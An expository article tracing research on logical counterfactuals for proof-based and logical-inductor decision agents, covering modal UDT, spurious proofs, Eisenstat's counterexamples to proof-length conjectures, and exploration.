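PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 is PA+1 with the extra axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. In the table, PA+n proves a formula if it is true at every world from n onwards, so the early worlds matter less for stronger systems. PrudentBot needs PA+1 because FairBot cooperates with the defector at world 0. That world counts for PA, so PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against the defector, but PA+1 can. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and it defects against the unconditional cooperator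 from world 2 on.

Barasz and colleagues checked these results with a computer program. In February 2015, Fallenstein and Nate Soares extended the program to handle proof-based agents in other decision problems. When they tried it on a variant of Newcomb's problem, its answer contradicted a proof they had worked out on a whiteboard, and the proof turned out to be wrong.

### Modal UDT

Slepnev expressed UDT in the same logic in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, published under the name cousin_it. The forum dates its copy to 2017, but readers were discussing the essay in 2014. It begins with one sentence A for the action and one sentence O for the outcome. It defines A by A ↔ □(A → O), so A is true exactly when PA proves that A implies O.

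If O is "not A", then A → O is equivalent to "not A", and the definition becomes A ↔ □¬A. A is true at world 0 and false from world 1 on, so in reality A is false and O is true. If O is A, then A → O is a tautology, A is true at every world, and O is also true. Whenever O depends on A in one of these ways, A takes the value that makes O true, although nothing in arithmetic causes anything else. Slepnev called the relation "logical causality". Demski objected to the name in the comments, because it suggested an account of arbitrary mathematical suppositions, such as what would follow if π were 3. The method evaluates only suppositions about the agent's actions.

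With more actions and outcomes, the agent becomes what researchers call modal UDT. In the form Fallenstein used, it does the following:

1. Go through the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order. If PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome", take the action and stop.
3. If the search finds nothing, take a default action.

This agent needs a halting oracle when it is written as a program, like Slepnev's 2011 agent, but not when it is written as a formula, and the table then gives its choice. The universe's formulas can mention the agent's action anywhere, because a universe program may run the agent. The agent is not allowed to run the universe, and its formulas can mention the outcome only inside □. This restriction guarantees that the agent and the universe together have a fixed point, so the agent's action is well defined.

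In the five-and-ten problem, the outcomes are $10 and $5. Suppose first that the agent checks the five before the ten. At world 0 everything counts as provable, including "if I take the five, I get $10", so the agent takes the five and gets $5. This makes the conditional false at world 0, so it is not provable at world 1 or any later world. At those worlds the agent moves on to check "if I take the ten, I get $10", which follows from the code of U() and is true at every world, so it takes the ten.

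If the agent checks the ten first, the genuine conditional is the first one it considers, and it takes the ten at every world.

| World | Five checked first | Ten checked first | Ten checked first, with an extra outcome of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the five | the ten | the ten |
| 1 | the ten | the ten | the five |
| 2 and later | the ten | the ten | the ten |

The agent takes the ten in every case, but what PA proves about the choice differs. In the middle column, "the agent does not take the five" is true at every world, so PA proves it. PA therefore also proves "if the agent takes the five, it gets $10" and any other claim with that premise. These conditionals are spurious, and the agent has access to them before it acts. They do no harm, because none of them gives a payoff higher than the $10 the agent gets.

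Fallenstein pointed this out in the comments after Slepnev had written that such conditionals would be unprovable. Slepnev accepted the corrected statement that the agent either gets the highest possible outcome or finds no spurious conditionals. Orthonormal summed up the change by saying that only the "malignant ones" need eliminating.

For problems in which PA can prove the genuine outcome of each action, the argument is short. By the argument from two values, a spurious conditional about an action means that PA can rule the action out, and so can prove that it leads to anything, including the outcome at the top of the agent's list. The agent considers that outcome first, so it acts on some conditional that promises it. If PA is sound, the agent gets what the conditional promises. (This is also why searching from the best outcome down does the work of the chicken rule.)

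The last column adds an outcome of $100, which neither bill yields, to the top of the list. No agent can get $100 here, so by the same argument PA can't prove that the agent rejects the five or that it rejects the ten, and there are no spurious conditionals. At world 0 the agent takes the ten without getting $100, so "If I take the ten, I get $100" fails at world 1. "If I take the five, I get $100" is still vacuously true at world 0, and the agent takes the five at world 1. At world 2 both claims about $100 have failed, and the agent settles on the ten.

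### "Evil" problems

Slepnev conceded in 2010 that a universe that can read an agent's code can single out that agent for punishment. Barasz and colleagues encountered this problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where for any agent X one can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. It seems unfair to blame X for doing badly against such an opponent, so it is more reasonable to ask that an agent do well when its payoff depends only on what it does.

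Fallenstein made the demand precise by calling a decision problem *provably extensional* if GL proves that whenever two agents take the same action, they get the same outcome. Any problem whose formulas mention the agent's action only outside □ is provably extensional. Examples are the five-and-ten problem and Newcomb's problem when the predictor works by running the agent.

Even this is not enough to guarantee success. A LessWrong contributor, drnickbone, argued that for every decision theory there is a fair problem on which it does badly while some simple alternative does well. Fallenstein turned the argument into formulas. The "evil" problem for a decision theory T works like this:

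- Work out which action T would take in this same problem.
- If the actual agent takes that action, give it the second-best outcome.
- If it takes any other action, give it the best outcome.

The description is circular, but T mentions the problem only inside □, so a fixed point exists. The problem is provably extensional, since it compares the agent's action with one particular action and treats all agents that act alike the same. However, T itself can never get the best outcome.

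If T is modal UDT with two actions, checked in the order 1, 2, then modal UDT always matches T, so PA proves that it gets the second-best outcome whatever it does. At world 0 it takes action 1. At world 1 the claim that action 1 leads to the best outcome fails, but the same claim about action 2 is still vacuously true, so it takes action 2. From world 2 on, both claims fail, so the agent checks the second-best outcome, finds that action 1 provably leads to it, and takes action 1. A program that always takes action 2 gets the best outcome in the same problem.

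One response to drnickbone's argument was that the rival wins only by thinking longer. The rival has to work out what the other agent does, and the losing agent could do equally well if someone told it what its rival decides. A program that always takes action 2 does no thinking, but whoever chose it for this problem had to know what modal UDT would do.

A different program in modal UDT's place would have got more. But if modal UDT had itself taken action 2, then on the natural reading the problem would have compared it with an agent that took action 2, and it would still have got the second-best outcome.

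### Stronger proof systems and the optimality result

Modal UDT can win in that problem if it searches for proofs in the stronger system PA+2. PA+2 excludes worlds 0 and 1, so it can prove that the ordinary version takes action 1.

| World | Searching in PA | Searching in PA+2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | action 1 |
| 1 | action 2 | action 1 |
| 2 | action 1 | action 1 |
| 3 and later | action 1 | action 2 |

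The stronger agent chooses action 2 and gets the best outcome. But it has its own evil problem, in which an agent with an even stronger system can do better.

In late 2014, Fallenstein showed that for every provably extensional decision problem, there is a true formula φ of GL such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get in that problem when it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom. The choice of φ can depend on the problem.

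The proof takes φ to be a list of what each action really leads to:

1. Because the problem is extensional, each action has one real outcome, which every agent that takes it receives. The formula φ states, for each action, what a program that always takes it would get.
2. With φ as an axiom, PA proves that if the agent takes the best action, it gets the best attainable outcome. The search will therefore find this conditional if it does not stop sooner.
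3. If the search stopped sooner at a better outcome, the agent would take the action in question. All the axioms are true, so the agent would really get that outcome, which no agent can get.
4. If it stopped sooner at the same outcome with a different action, the agent would get the best attainable outcome anyway.

This result is modest on its own, because φ gives the agent the information it was supposed to work out. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* replaces the list with a weaker requirement. Modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision theory T in GL if modal UDT's proof system can prove which action T takes in the problem and what T gets. The system can then prove that any agent that takes this action gets that outcome, so modal UDT's search reaches that conditional unless it has already found something at least as good. This is also a precise answer to the complaint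 about evil problems, because a rival can do better only when modal UDT's proof system cannot prove what the rival does.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that specially chosen axioms are unnecessary. For each provably extensional problem, modal UDT performs optimally with PA+n for all sufficiently large n. This works because, in the table of worlds, a system that disregards all the worlds before the relevant formulas settle can prove or refute each of them correctly. The result also holds for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule. Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran had also proved a more complicated version of the result for agents that search only proofs of limited length.

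No fixed n is enough for every problem. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* makes this point about agents that search only in PA. Suppose modal UDT has 102 actions with known outcomes, and the outcome at the top of its list is one that none of them yields. As in the last column of the table for the two bills, the agent tries a new action at each world until it has tried all of them, and it settles only at world 102. PA+100 excludes worlds 0 to 99, but the agent takes different actions at worlds 100 and 101, so PA+100 can't prove what it does. The post also describes environments in which an "escalating" agent, which moves to a stronger system with each new proof search, does worse than a program that always takes the same action.

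Barasz and colleagues describe a similar limit in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They define a series of increasingly slow variants of FairBot. A modal agent that defects against the unconditional defector cannot achieve mutual cooperation with any variant that is slow enough, because each modal agent can look only a finite distance along the sequence of worlds.

The requirement that a problem be extensional is also stricter than it looks. GL only allows exchanging formulas that are *provably* equivalent, and two agents may take the same action without PA being able to prove it. Suppose one agent always takes action 1, and another takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. Both in fact take action 1, but a universe that rewards only agents that provably take action 1 rewards just the first, because PA can't prove its own consistency. The optimality result does not cover universes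 like this one, which refer to what PA can prove about the agent, and in some of them modal UDT takes the worse action.

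## 2015 to 2016: false counterfactuals that survive the first remedy

The chicken rule stops PA from ruling out any of the agent's actions, and modal UDT's best-first search keeps a proof that rules one out from doing harm in problems like the two bills. Neither ensures that PA proves only correct payoffs. In 2015 Fallenstein published a variant of the five-and-ten problem in which PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, but the payoff for the better action is wrong.

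In dollars, the problem is this:

- Action 2 pays 5.
- Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1. In that case it pays 0.

If PA is sound, it never proves that an agent won't take an action that the agent does take. So any agent that takes action 1 gets 10, including a program that always returns 1. But modal UDT takes action 2. The table of worlds shows how this happens when the agent considers action 1 first.

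| World | Is it provable that the agent does not take action 1? | Action taken | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | action 1 | 0 |
| 1 | no | action 2 | 5 |
| 2 and later | no | action 2 | 5 |

At world 0 everything counts as provable, so the agent "proves" that action 1 yields 10 and takes it. But the universe, which "proves" that the agent doesn't take action 1, yields 0. At world 1, the claim that action 1 yields 10 has already failed once, while the claim that action 2 yields 10 is still vacuously true, so the agent takes action 2. From world 2 on, the first claim that holds at every earlier world is the genuine one, that action 2 yields 5.

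The agent takes action 1 only at world 0, where it gets 0. "If the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" is therefore true at every world, and PA proves it. PA does not prove that the agent rejects action 1, because the agent takes it at world 0. So the false payoff is the only one PA proves for action 1.

Löb's theorem gives the same answer without the table. The agent can prove that action 2 yields 5, so its search ends no later than that proof. It takes action 1 only if it has first proved that action 1 yields 10 or 5. Suppose PA proves that action 1 yields 0. If the agent takes action 1 anyway, PA has proved two different values for it, and so proves that the agent doesn't take it. By the rules of the problem, action 1 then yields 0. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if it is provable that action 1 yields 0, then action 1 yields 0", and by Löb's theorem it proves that action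 1 yields 0.

### The models in which the agent acts otherwise

Fallenstein explains the mistake in terms of models of PA. PA proves that action 1 pays 0 if and only if it pays 0 in every model where the agent takes it. A proof-based agent in effect treats these models as the possible situations in which it acts differently, although all but one of them differ from the natural numbers.

The agent takes action 2, so any model in which it takes action 1 is nonstandard, meaning that it has elements beyond the ordinary numbers. One of these elements can satisfy the formula for "code number of a proof that the agent does not take action 1", although no such proof exists. In that model, the chicken rule, or the part of modal UDT's search that plays the same role, makes the agent take action 1. According to Fallenstein, models of this kind are in general the only ones in which an agent takes an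 action that it really rejects.

The chicken rule gives every action a consistent theory of what follows from it, as intended. But for a rejected action, that theory describes what happens when the agent takes an action it provably does not take. This is harmless in the ordinary five-and-ten problem, because U() returns $10 for taking the ten in every model, but it matters when the payoff depends on what is provable.

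If the problem stays the same, the agent can avoid this failure by using a stronger proof system. PA+1 excludes world 0, so an agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 takes action 1 at every world and gets 10 from world 1 on. But if someone changes the problem so that it depends on what PA+1 proves about the agent, the stronger agent fails in the same way.

Agents already did badly on their "evil" problems, but Fallenstein thought this failure was worse. An agent can't do better on its evil problem by acting differently, but in the new problem it could have had 10 by taking action 1.

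The agent also gets no warning that its counterfactual is false. Fallenstein contrasts this problem with one that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. In that problem, PA can't prove what action 1 leads to, so a designer would know not to expect a good choice. In this one, every action has one provable payoff. Modal UDT even counts as optimal here by the standard Fallenstein had proposed, because that standard judges an agent by its own counterfactuals and so uses the same false conditional.

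### Judging a conditional by the length of its proof

If provable conditionals can be false as counterfactuals, an agent needs a test other than provability to tell the true ones from the false ones. One candidate was proof length, since the conditionals that state the real payoffs of the two bills have very short proofs.

A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested such a test in 2011. A conditional P → Q would be "silly" if the easiest way to prove it was to prove that P is false or that Q is true, meaning that either of those had a shorter proof than P → Q itself. The reader also suggested trusting any conditional that can be proved without knowing anything about the agent's code, though probably not only those. The second test is too strict for Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent needs to know its own code.

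Slepnev replied that others working on the problem had already proposed both ideas. He could defeat the first by tampering with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, which would lead the test into a Löbian trap. Any proof that an agent using the test behaves well would then have to depend on the exact order in which the system lists its proofs, and nobody knew how to reason formally about that.

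Scott Garrabrant revived the idea at a MIRI workshop on decision theory in May 2015. In Garrabrant's wording, with P and Q for the two sentences, the conjecture was:

For sentences P and Q, if the shortest proof of P → Q is much shorter than the shortest proof of P → not-Q, then Q is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of P.

This is close to the 2011 test. When P → Q has a short proof, the shortest proof of P → not-Q is about as long as the shortest proof that P is false, by the argument from two values. In effect, under the conjecture, an agent can trust what it derives from a false supposition if the derivation is much shorter than any refutation of the supposition.

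Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be wrong, but they could not find a good counterexample. They came to call it the "Trolljecture". Garrabrant left three parts of it informal on purpose.

No one has defined "legitimate counterfactual consequence", and a definition would solve many of the open problems in the field, so Garrabrant gave examples instead. If the logic problem 3-SAT had a fast solution, so would every problem whose solutions are quick to check. This is a legitimate consequence whether or not 3-SAT really has one. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box being empty is a legitimate consequence of taking both boxes, even for someone who takes only one.

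"Much shorter" could mean half as long until someone found a counterexample for which the exact figure mattered. Garrabrant could have said only that *some* computable function makes the conjecture true, but then no single pair of sentences could have refuted it. Garrabrant also named no proof system, to exclude cases in which people reject a conditional because its rival has a very short proof in a stronger system but no proof in PA.

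The conjecture gives a sufficient condition for a legitimate counterfactual but does not define one. It does not apply to a supposition that can be refuted in a line or two, because both conditionals then have short proofs.

### Eisenstat's counterexample

Sam Eisenstat soon found a counterexample, first in a comment on the conjecture and then, in a simpler form, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The universe program U() does the following:

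- if A() = 1 and PA is consistent, return 10
- if A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent, return 0
- otherwise, return 5

The agent A() returns 1 if PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10, and otherwise it returns 2. This is nearly modal UDT. Action 2 yields 5, so if the agent can't prove that action 1 yields 10, it doesn't need to search further.

PA is consistent, so it seems clear that action 1 would pay 10. But PA can prove that it pays 0:

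1. Suppose A() = 1.
2. By the code of A(), PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10.
3. PA can check that this proof exists and that the agent acts on it, so PA also proves A() = 1.
4. PA therefore proves U() = 10.
5. U() returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
6. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent.
7. By the code of U(), the agent gets 0.

PA can carry out the whole argument, including the use of Gödel's theorem at line 6, so it proves A() = 1 → U() = 0. Eisenstat also gives a variant that assumes A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0, and shows that PA with this assumption added would prove its own consistency. The assumption therefore contradicts PA, by Gödel's theorem.

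PA can't prove the opposite conditional, that the agent gets something other than 0 if it takes action 1, because this conditional fails in a model of PA in which PA is inconsistent. In that model, every search for a proof succeeds, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. Since PA has a short proof that the agent gets 0 if it takes action 1, and no proof of the opposite, Garrabrant's conjecture implies that the agent would get 0 if it took action 1. PA also proves that if the agent takes action 1, then PA is inconsistent, and it doesn't prove the opposite. The conjecture therefore implies that taking action 1 would make PA inconsistent.

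The agent actually takes action 2 and gets 5. *Troll Bridge* gives a later version of this example, in which a troll blows up a bridge.

A missing proof has no length to compare, so Eisenstat limits the agent's search to proofs of length at most n. The argument above still works, and its length grows only with log n. Because the agent's search now ends, PA can prove that the agent doesn't take action 1, and therefore that taking action 1 yields 10. But this proof must be longer than n. Otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1. That can't happen, because PA has proved that taking action 1 yields 0, while PA's consistency means that it yields 10. So for large n, the false conditional has a much shorter proof than the true one.

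Fallenstein noticed that the problem from the earlier post also refutes the conjecture, since PA proves in that problem that action 1 yields 0 and can't prove that it yields 10. But someone could object that the problem is unfair to the agent because the outcome depends on what PA can prove about the agent. In Eisenstat's universe, the outcome depends only on the action and on whether PA is consistent, which is a fact about arithmetic that the agent can't influence.

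The problem is provably extensional, so Fallenstein and Herreshoff's optimality result applies, and an agent that searches in PA+1 does take action 1. But Eisenstat points out that the example can be adapted to other theories that extend PA, as long as the universe's theory includes the agent's. If action 1 yields 10 only when PA+1 is consistent, the agent that uses PA+1 also chooses wrongly.

### Whether to trust the proof or the intuition

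The example refutes the conjecture only if the agent really would get 10 by taking action 1. A defender of the conjecture could say that nobody has reliable intuitions about what would happen if a program returned something it doesn't return. Eisenstat agrees that one might give some probability to both 0 and 10. Even so, it would be surprising if the right account of counterfactuals were *certain* of 0, the less intuitive answer.

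Eisenstat's main argument concerns line 2 of the proof, where PA derives from the supposition that the agent takes action 1 that the agent's search succeeded. The inference is valid, but it goes from effect to cause, since the search causes the agent's action. When people ask what would happen if the agent took action 1, they don't mean to change what PA can prove.

Causal reasoning in statistics has a standard way to avoid this. A Bayesian network represents causes and effects as a diagram of nodes and arrows. To work out what would happen if a variable had some value, one sets it to that value and removes the arrows leading into it, so the change can affect only things the variable causes. For example, pushing a barometer's needle to "storm" doesn't bring a storm, though seeing it there is a reason to expect one. In Eisenstat's problem, this would mean cutting the link from the proof search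 to the action and keeping the fact that PA is consistent, so action 1 would yield 10. But there was no established way to draw such a diagram for statements of arithmetic.

A different defence is that counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows. People know that PA is consistent, so for them action 1 would pay 10. PA cannot prove this, so perhaps an agent reasoning in PA may regard itself as controlling PA's consistency. A commenter suggested that the agent could consistently think that by choosing freely it *causes* arithmetic to be inconsistent, but mostly didn't believe this defence. Eisenstat considered the idea in the original comment and objected that a reasoner that doesn't know whether PA is consistent should have no opinion about what action 1 pays. PA, however, proves a specific payoff for action 1, and the proof has to connect the action with a fact that nobody expected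 the agent to affect.

General rules for counterfactuals don't rule out the error either. After the workshop, one participant read "if X, then Y would be the case" as "PA proves X → Y" and compared these provable conditionals with three axioms that David Galles and Judea Pearl had proposed in 1998 for causal counterfactuals. The first axiom is that supposing X makes X true. The second is that if supposing X brings about W, then supposing W as well changes nothing. Provable conditionals always satisfy these two, so the false conditional in Eisenstat's problem does too.

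The third axiom, reversibility, can fail. If two facts form a loop, so that each would bring about the other, the axiom requires both to hold even when neither is assumed. Two statements break this rule if PA can prove them equivalent but can't prove or disprove either one, because assuming either gives the other, yet PA proves neither on its own. A commenter thought this might be a merit, since a causal loop can have more than one stable state.

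*Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds*, which Garrabrant wrote shortly before the conjecture, studies what a causal account of logic would require. It defines a "world" as any set of sentences of arithmetic, consistent or not, and each sentence P has a world that results from correctly supposing P. One approach scores every world and picks the highest-scoring one that contains P. Another places sentences in a causal diagram without loops and lets a change spread only along the arrows. Garrabrant proved that the two approaches allow exactly the same counterfactuals.

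Both approaches work only if there is no cycle of sentences in which each belongs to the world of the one before it, the first belongs to the world of the last, and the worlds are not all the same. Two sentences that are clearly counterfactual consequences of each other but lead to different worlds would be enough to show that neither approach can be right. Garrabrant left open whether such a pair exists.

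Eisenstat was pessimistic about finding the causal order. It seems absurd that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. Putting the agent's action first and everything else after it is easy, and it works wherever proof-based UDT works. But it fails in Eisenstat's problem, because it treats everything that provably follows from the action as its effect.

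### Later versions of the proof-length test

Proof lengths have a further disadvantage, which Garrabrant pointed out in July 2015 in *An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior*. Two proof systems can prove exactly the same theorems but need proofs of very different lengths, so a test based on length may depend on an arbitrary choice of system. Garrabrant proposed a procedure that might have the same advantages without this dependence, based on a method of Demski's for building a theory from random sentences:

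1. Start with a theory that contains only the supposition P.
2. Draw a sentence at random, with shorter sentences more likely.
3. If the sentence is true and doesn't contradict the theory so far, add it.
4. Repeat without end. The probability of Q, given P, is the chance that the finished theory implies Q.

For every sentence, the finished theory implies either that sentence or its negation. One of the two is true, and the procedure will eventually draw the true one and add it, unless the theory already implies the opposite. The probabilities are therefore coherent, and P gets probability 1. Garrabrant expected good counterfactuals because, if P → Q has a simple proof, the procedure will probably draw the few simple axioms that the proof needs before it draws anything that decides Q directly. Garrabrant presented this as an intuition that might be very wrong.

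The procedure can go wrong when P is an action that the agent doesn't take, because every material conditional with P as its premise is then true. It can draw "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" about as easily as "if A() = 1, then U() = 10", and whichever it draws first can end up in the theory. The procedure also can't be carried out, even approximately, unless PA or some approximable theory replaces the set of all true sentences.

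Patrick LaVictoire returned to proof lengths in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* (2016), after discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at another MIRI workshop. The new version gives each sentence Q a value between 0 and 1, which LaVictoire interprets as a probability:

value of Q = (length of the shortest proof of not-Q) / (length of the shortest proof of Q + length of the shortest proof of not-Q)

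If the shortest proof of Q has 100 characters and the shortest proof of not-Q has 9,900, the value of Q is 0.99. The value is 1 if only Q has a proof and 0 if only not-Q has one. The formula still gives an answer when the axioms contradict one another, because everything is then provable but some proofs are longer than others.

LaVictoire uses this to add facts that should stay fixed. In Eisenstat's problem, the axioms now include "PA is consistent" as well as A() = 1. Together they are contradictory, because PA proves that if A() = 1 then PA is inconsistent. But U() = 10 has a very short proof, which needs only the code of U() and the two added axioms. The proof that U() = 0 has to go through Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and is much longer. The statement U() = 10 therefore gets a value close to 1, which matches intuition. LaVictoire expected the method to handle Fallenstein's problem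 as well.

The revived conjecture was that this works for every agent and universe written in provability logic, if the axioms include the consistency of a strong enough system. It concerned how an outside observer should judge the agent's options. LaVictoire made no claim about agents that use these values to choose, and such agents can't themselves be written in provability logic.

LaVictoire also explained that when a supposition is easy to refute, no value can be very close to 0 or 1, because a short contradiction gives every sentence a short proof. This seems reasonable in some cases. A mathematician could say a good deal about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because the theorem's proof is very long, but much less about what it would be like if an elementary sum came out differently. The history of set theory fits less well, because mathematicians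 reasoned mostly coherently with its axioms before Bertrand Russell found a paradox in them, although the contradiction was only a few steps away.

Eisenstat refuted the revived conjecture too, and LaVictoire added a note to the post saying so. Eisenstat later said there was nothing deep about the second counterexample, because it is easy to write statements that are hard to evaluate. Proof length measures how much work it takes to reach a conclusion, which need not be related to what depends on what. Slepnev's 2012 example with the added computation relied on the same fact.

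*Counterfactual Induction*, a later post, builds proof lengths into a system of prices for mathematical statements. It starts from the observation that people work out how a lumber shortage in Estonia would affect pencil prices by imagining the shortage and considering what happens to pencils. They seldom judge a supposition by dividing one probability by another. The system similarly assigns values directly within an impossible world.

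The post's first idea was to value a statement by how much sooner a contradiction follows when the statement is added to the supposition. But if the statement is unrelated to the supposition, adding it or its negation brings the contradiction no closer, so both get a value of 1, although their values should add up to 1. The post therefore imposes further conditions, but even these don't always yield probabilities. For example, if exactly one of four events must happen, the conditions on how values combine allow every set of one, two or three events to have a value of about ½. The values of the four sets of three events then total about 2, but in any probability distribution they would total 3. The author was fairly sure that values meeting all five conditions always exist for a suitable supposition, but could show this for only four of the conditions.

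## 2016 to 2018: probability, learning and random exploration

Proof-based agents go wrong when they can work out their own choice, so people often suggest keeping the agent uncertain of that choice. An agent may know its source code perfectly but can't be sure that its hardware will run the code correctly. If every action has a probability above zero, conditional probabilities at least avoid division by zero. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a little uncertainty often fails to help.

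### Why uncertainty is not enough

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can fail in the usual way inside that 95%. In an example with invented numbers, the bills also pay their face value in the other 5% of cases, and the agent evaluates those cases correctly. It takes the ten unless its proofs give the five a higher expected value. Let P be the sentence that, in the five-and-ten problem, taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 0.

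1. Suppose the search finds a proof of P.
2. The agent values the five at 5 and the ten at 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.
3. It takes the five, which makes P true, since the claim about the ten is then vacuous.
4. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P.

The correct 5% raises the value of the ten from 0 to only 50 cents. With these payoffs, the correct part would outweigh the spurious part only if the agent gave more than a 50% probability to being in some other situation.

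An agent can also be sure of its situation but unsure of its own action. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent almost always takes the left path. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it go right, but it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. The agent therefore expects going right to turn out badly. If it goes left because of that expectation, its reasoning has gone wrong, whichever path is better.

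Here is the example with invented numbers. The left path is worth 5, and the right path is worth 10 to an agent in working order. One time in a million, a cosmic ray damages the agent, which then goes right and ends up with −100. It never goes right otherwise. The expected value of going right, given that the agent goes right, is:

(0.000001 × −100) / 0.000001 = −100

The agent compares −100 with 5 and goes left. Making the cosmic ray rarer would not change this, because its probability cancels out. The calculation correctly predicts that this agent gets −100 whenever it goes right. But it doesn't show what an undamaged agent would find there, and the undamaged agent never goes right to find out. This is a spurious counterfactual that involves no proofs.

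### Exploration

In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*, a reader called Gurkenglas proposed building the uncertainty into the action. The agent chooses a probability of taking the ten, which can be very close to 0 or 1 but never equal to either. It then searches for a proof of how its expected payoff depends on that probability, assuming the relationship is linear.

Suppose the agent proves that the five is worth 5 and the ten is worth 0, so it takes the ten with a tiny probability, ε. According to the proof, its expected payoff is 5 − 5ε. Since the ten is really worth 10, the expected payoff is actually 5 + 5ε. The proved statement is false even though the agent acts on it, so Löb's theorem can't make it true.

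Garrabrant replied that this was a grain of exploration and not just of uncertainty, because the agent really does take the ten now and then. If it only *believed* that it might take the ten, that would be worse, because the belief would be unjustified.

Taking each action with some small probability so that its results can be observed goes by the name of epsilon-exploration. To see its effect on the paths, suppose the agent also goes right 0.5% of the time in order to explore, and gets 10 each time. The expected value of going right is now:

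(0.005 × 10 + 0.000001 × −100) / 0.005001 ≈ 9.98

Undamaged trips to the right now outnumber damaged ones by 5,000 to 1. The agent compares 9.98 with 5 and starts going right by choice. In practice, it would have to learn these values by facing similar decisions many times.

Exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. If it could prove that it was not about to explore, it could again prove which action it would reject, and spurious proofs would return. An agent that learns from experience has a similar problem, because it could conclude that going right is worth 10 on exploration rounds and keep its estimate of −100 for all other rounds. Exploration may be its only source of data about some actions, so it must not be able to dismiss that data as a special case.

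To address this, Demski and Garrabrant recommend that the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. For example, the agent might take the five whenever it gives that action a probability below 1%. A confident prediction that it will take the ten then makes it take the five, so the prediction is wrong. This is the chicken rule with a high probability in place of a proof, except that the exploring agent sometimes actually takes the worse action.

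### Logical inductors

Analysing this rule requires an account of how a program can be uncertain about its own output. Standard probability theory doesn't provide one, because it gives every logical truth probability 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented an algorithm that gives probabilities to all the statements of a formal language, such as the language of PA, and revises them as it computes.

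The probabilities work like prices in a stock market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. A separate process slowly proves theorems, which settle the value of some shares. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of daily prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit, meaning that no such strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if a program can compute it in polynomial time, so that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number.

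Many useful properties follow from this condition. For example, if nobody has a quick way to predict distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7, because traders could profit by selling if the price stayed at 20%. Logical inductors also learn to predict their own current probabilities, which matters for an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose actions.

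A theorem in *Logical Induction* covers the kind of self-reference that exploration needs. For each day, there is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on that day is below 1 cent. If the price were clearly below 1 cent, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it. If the price were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would sell. Traders must adjust their orders gradually as the price changes, which guarantees that a stable price exists. These prices converge to 1 cent, so closely that efficient traders can't tell which side they are on.

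An agent can explore on the days when this sentence is true. The proportion of such days keeps returning to about 1%, and no efficient method can find a bias in the price that would predict them. The agent's program is still deterministic, but pseudorandom exploration is enough.

Garrabrant and colleagues also considered whether logical inductors could answer questions about impossible suppositions. Until the deductive process has ruled out a false statement, the market's prices must allow for its being true, and if the refutation takes a long time, those prices are probably reasonable. But they had no theorem guaranteeing this, and the false statement's probability eventually goes to 0. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and is meant to show what good reasoning under this kind of uncertainty could look like.

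### Choosing with a logical inductor

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, which Garrabrant posted in April 2017, shows that an agent built from a logical inductor in the obvious way can take the five forever. This agent computes the expected utility of each action conditional on taking it, then takes the action with the higher value.

Garrabrant's example is a market in which one trader starts with most of the money. This trader makes conditional bets, which the market cancels if the condition turns out false. It uses its wealth to hold the expected payoff at about $5 given that the agent takes the five, and at about $0 given that the agent takes the ten, so the agent takes the five. The first set of bets is accurate, and the market cancels the second. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. No other trader has enough money to correct the price.

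The example shows that *some* logical inductors mislead the agent, not that all do. In the comments, Eisenstat explained that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often look at the worst case. Eisenstat expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called the question difficult.

Exploration removes this trader's advantage. Whenever the agent gives either bill a probability below ε, it now takes that bill. Each time it explores the ten, it gets $10, and the trader loses money on its bets that the ten would be worth almost nothing. Eventually the trader runs out of money, and the agent learns to take the ten on all but a fraction ε of the rounds.

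A commenter, William_S, asked whether it would be enough to add wealthy traders who bet that each action has a probability of at least ε. Eisenstat answered that the dominant trader would still lose nothing, because its bets on the ten count only if the agent takes the ten. Garrabrant later made the same point in a reply to Gurkenglas, that believing an action might happen is no substitute for taking it.

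Slepnev commented that agents with halting oracles or in provability logic don't need the chicken rule here, and suggested that the obstacle came from the approximation. Eisenstat agreed that provability methods solve this example and can be fitted into logical induction. But the aim was to handle problems where the agent lacks the computing power to prove the payoffs and must generalise from experience.

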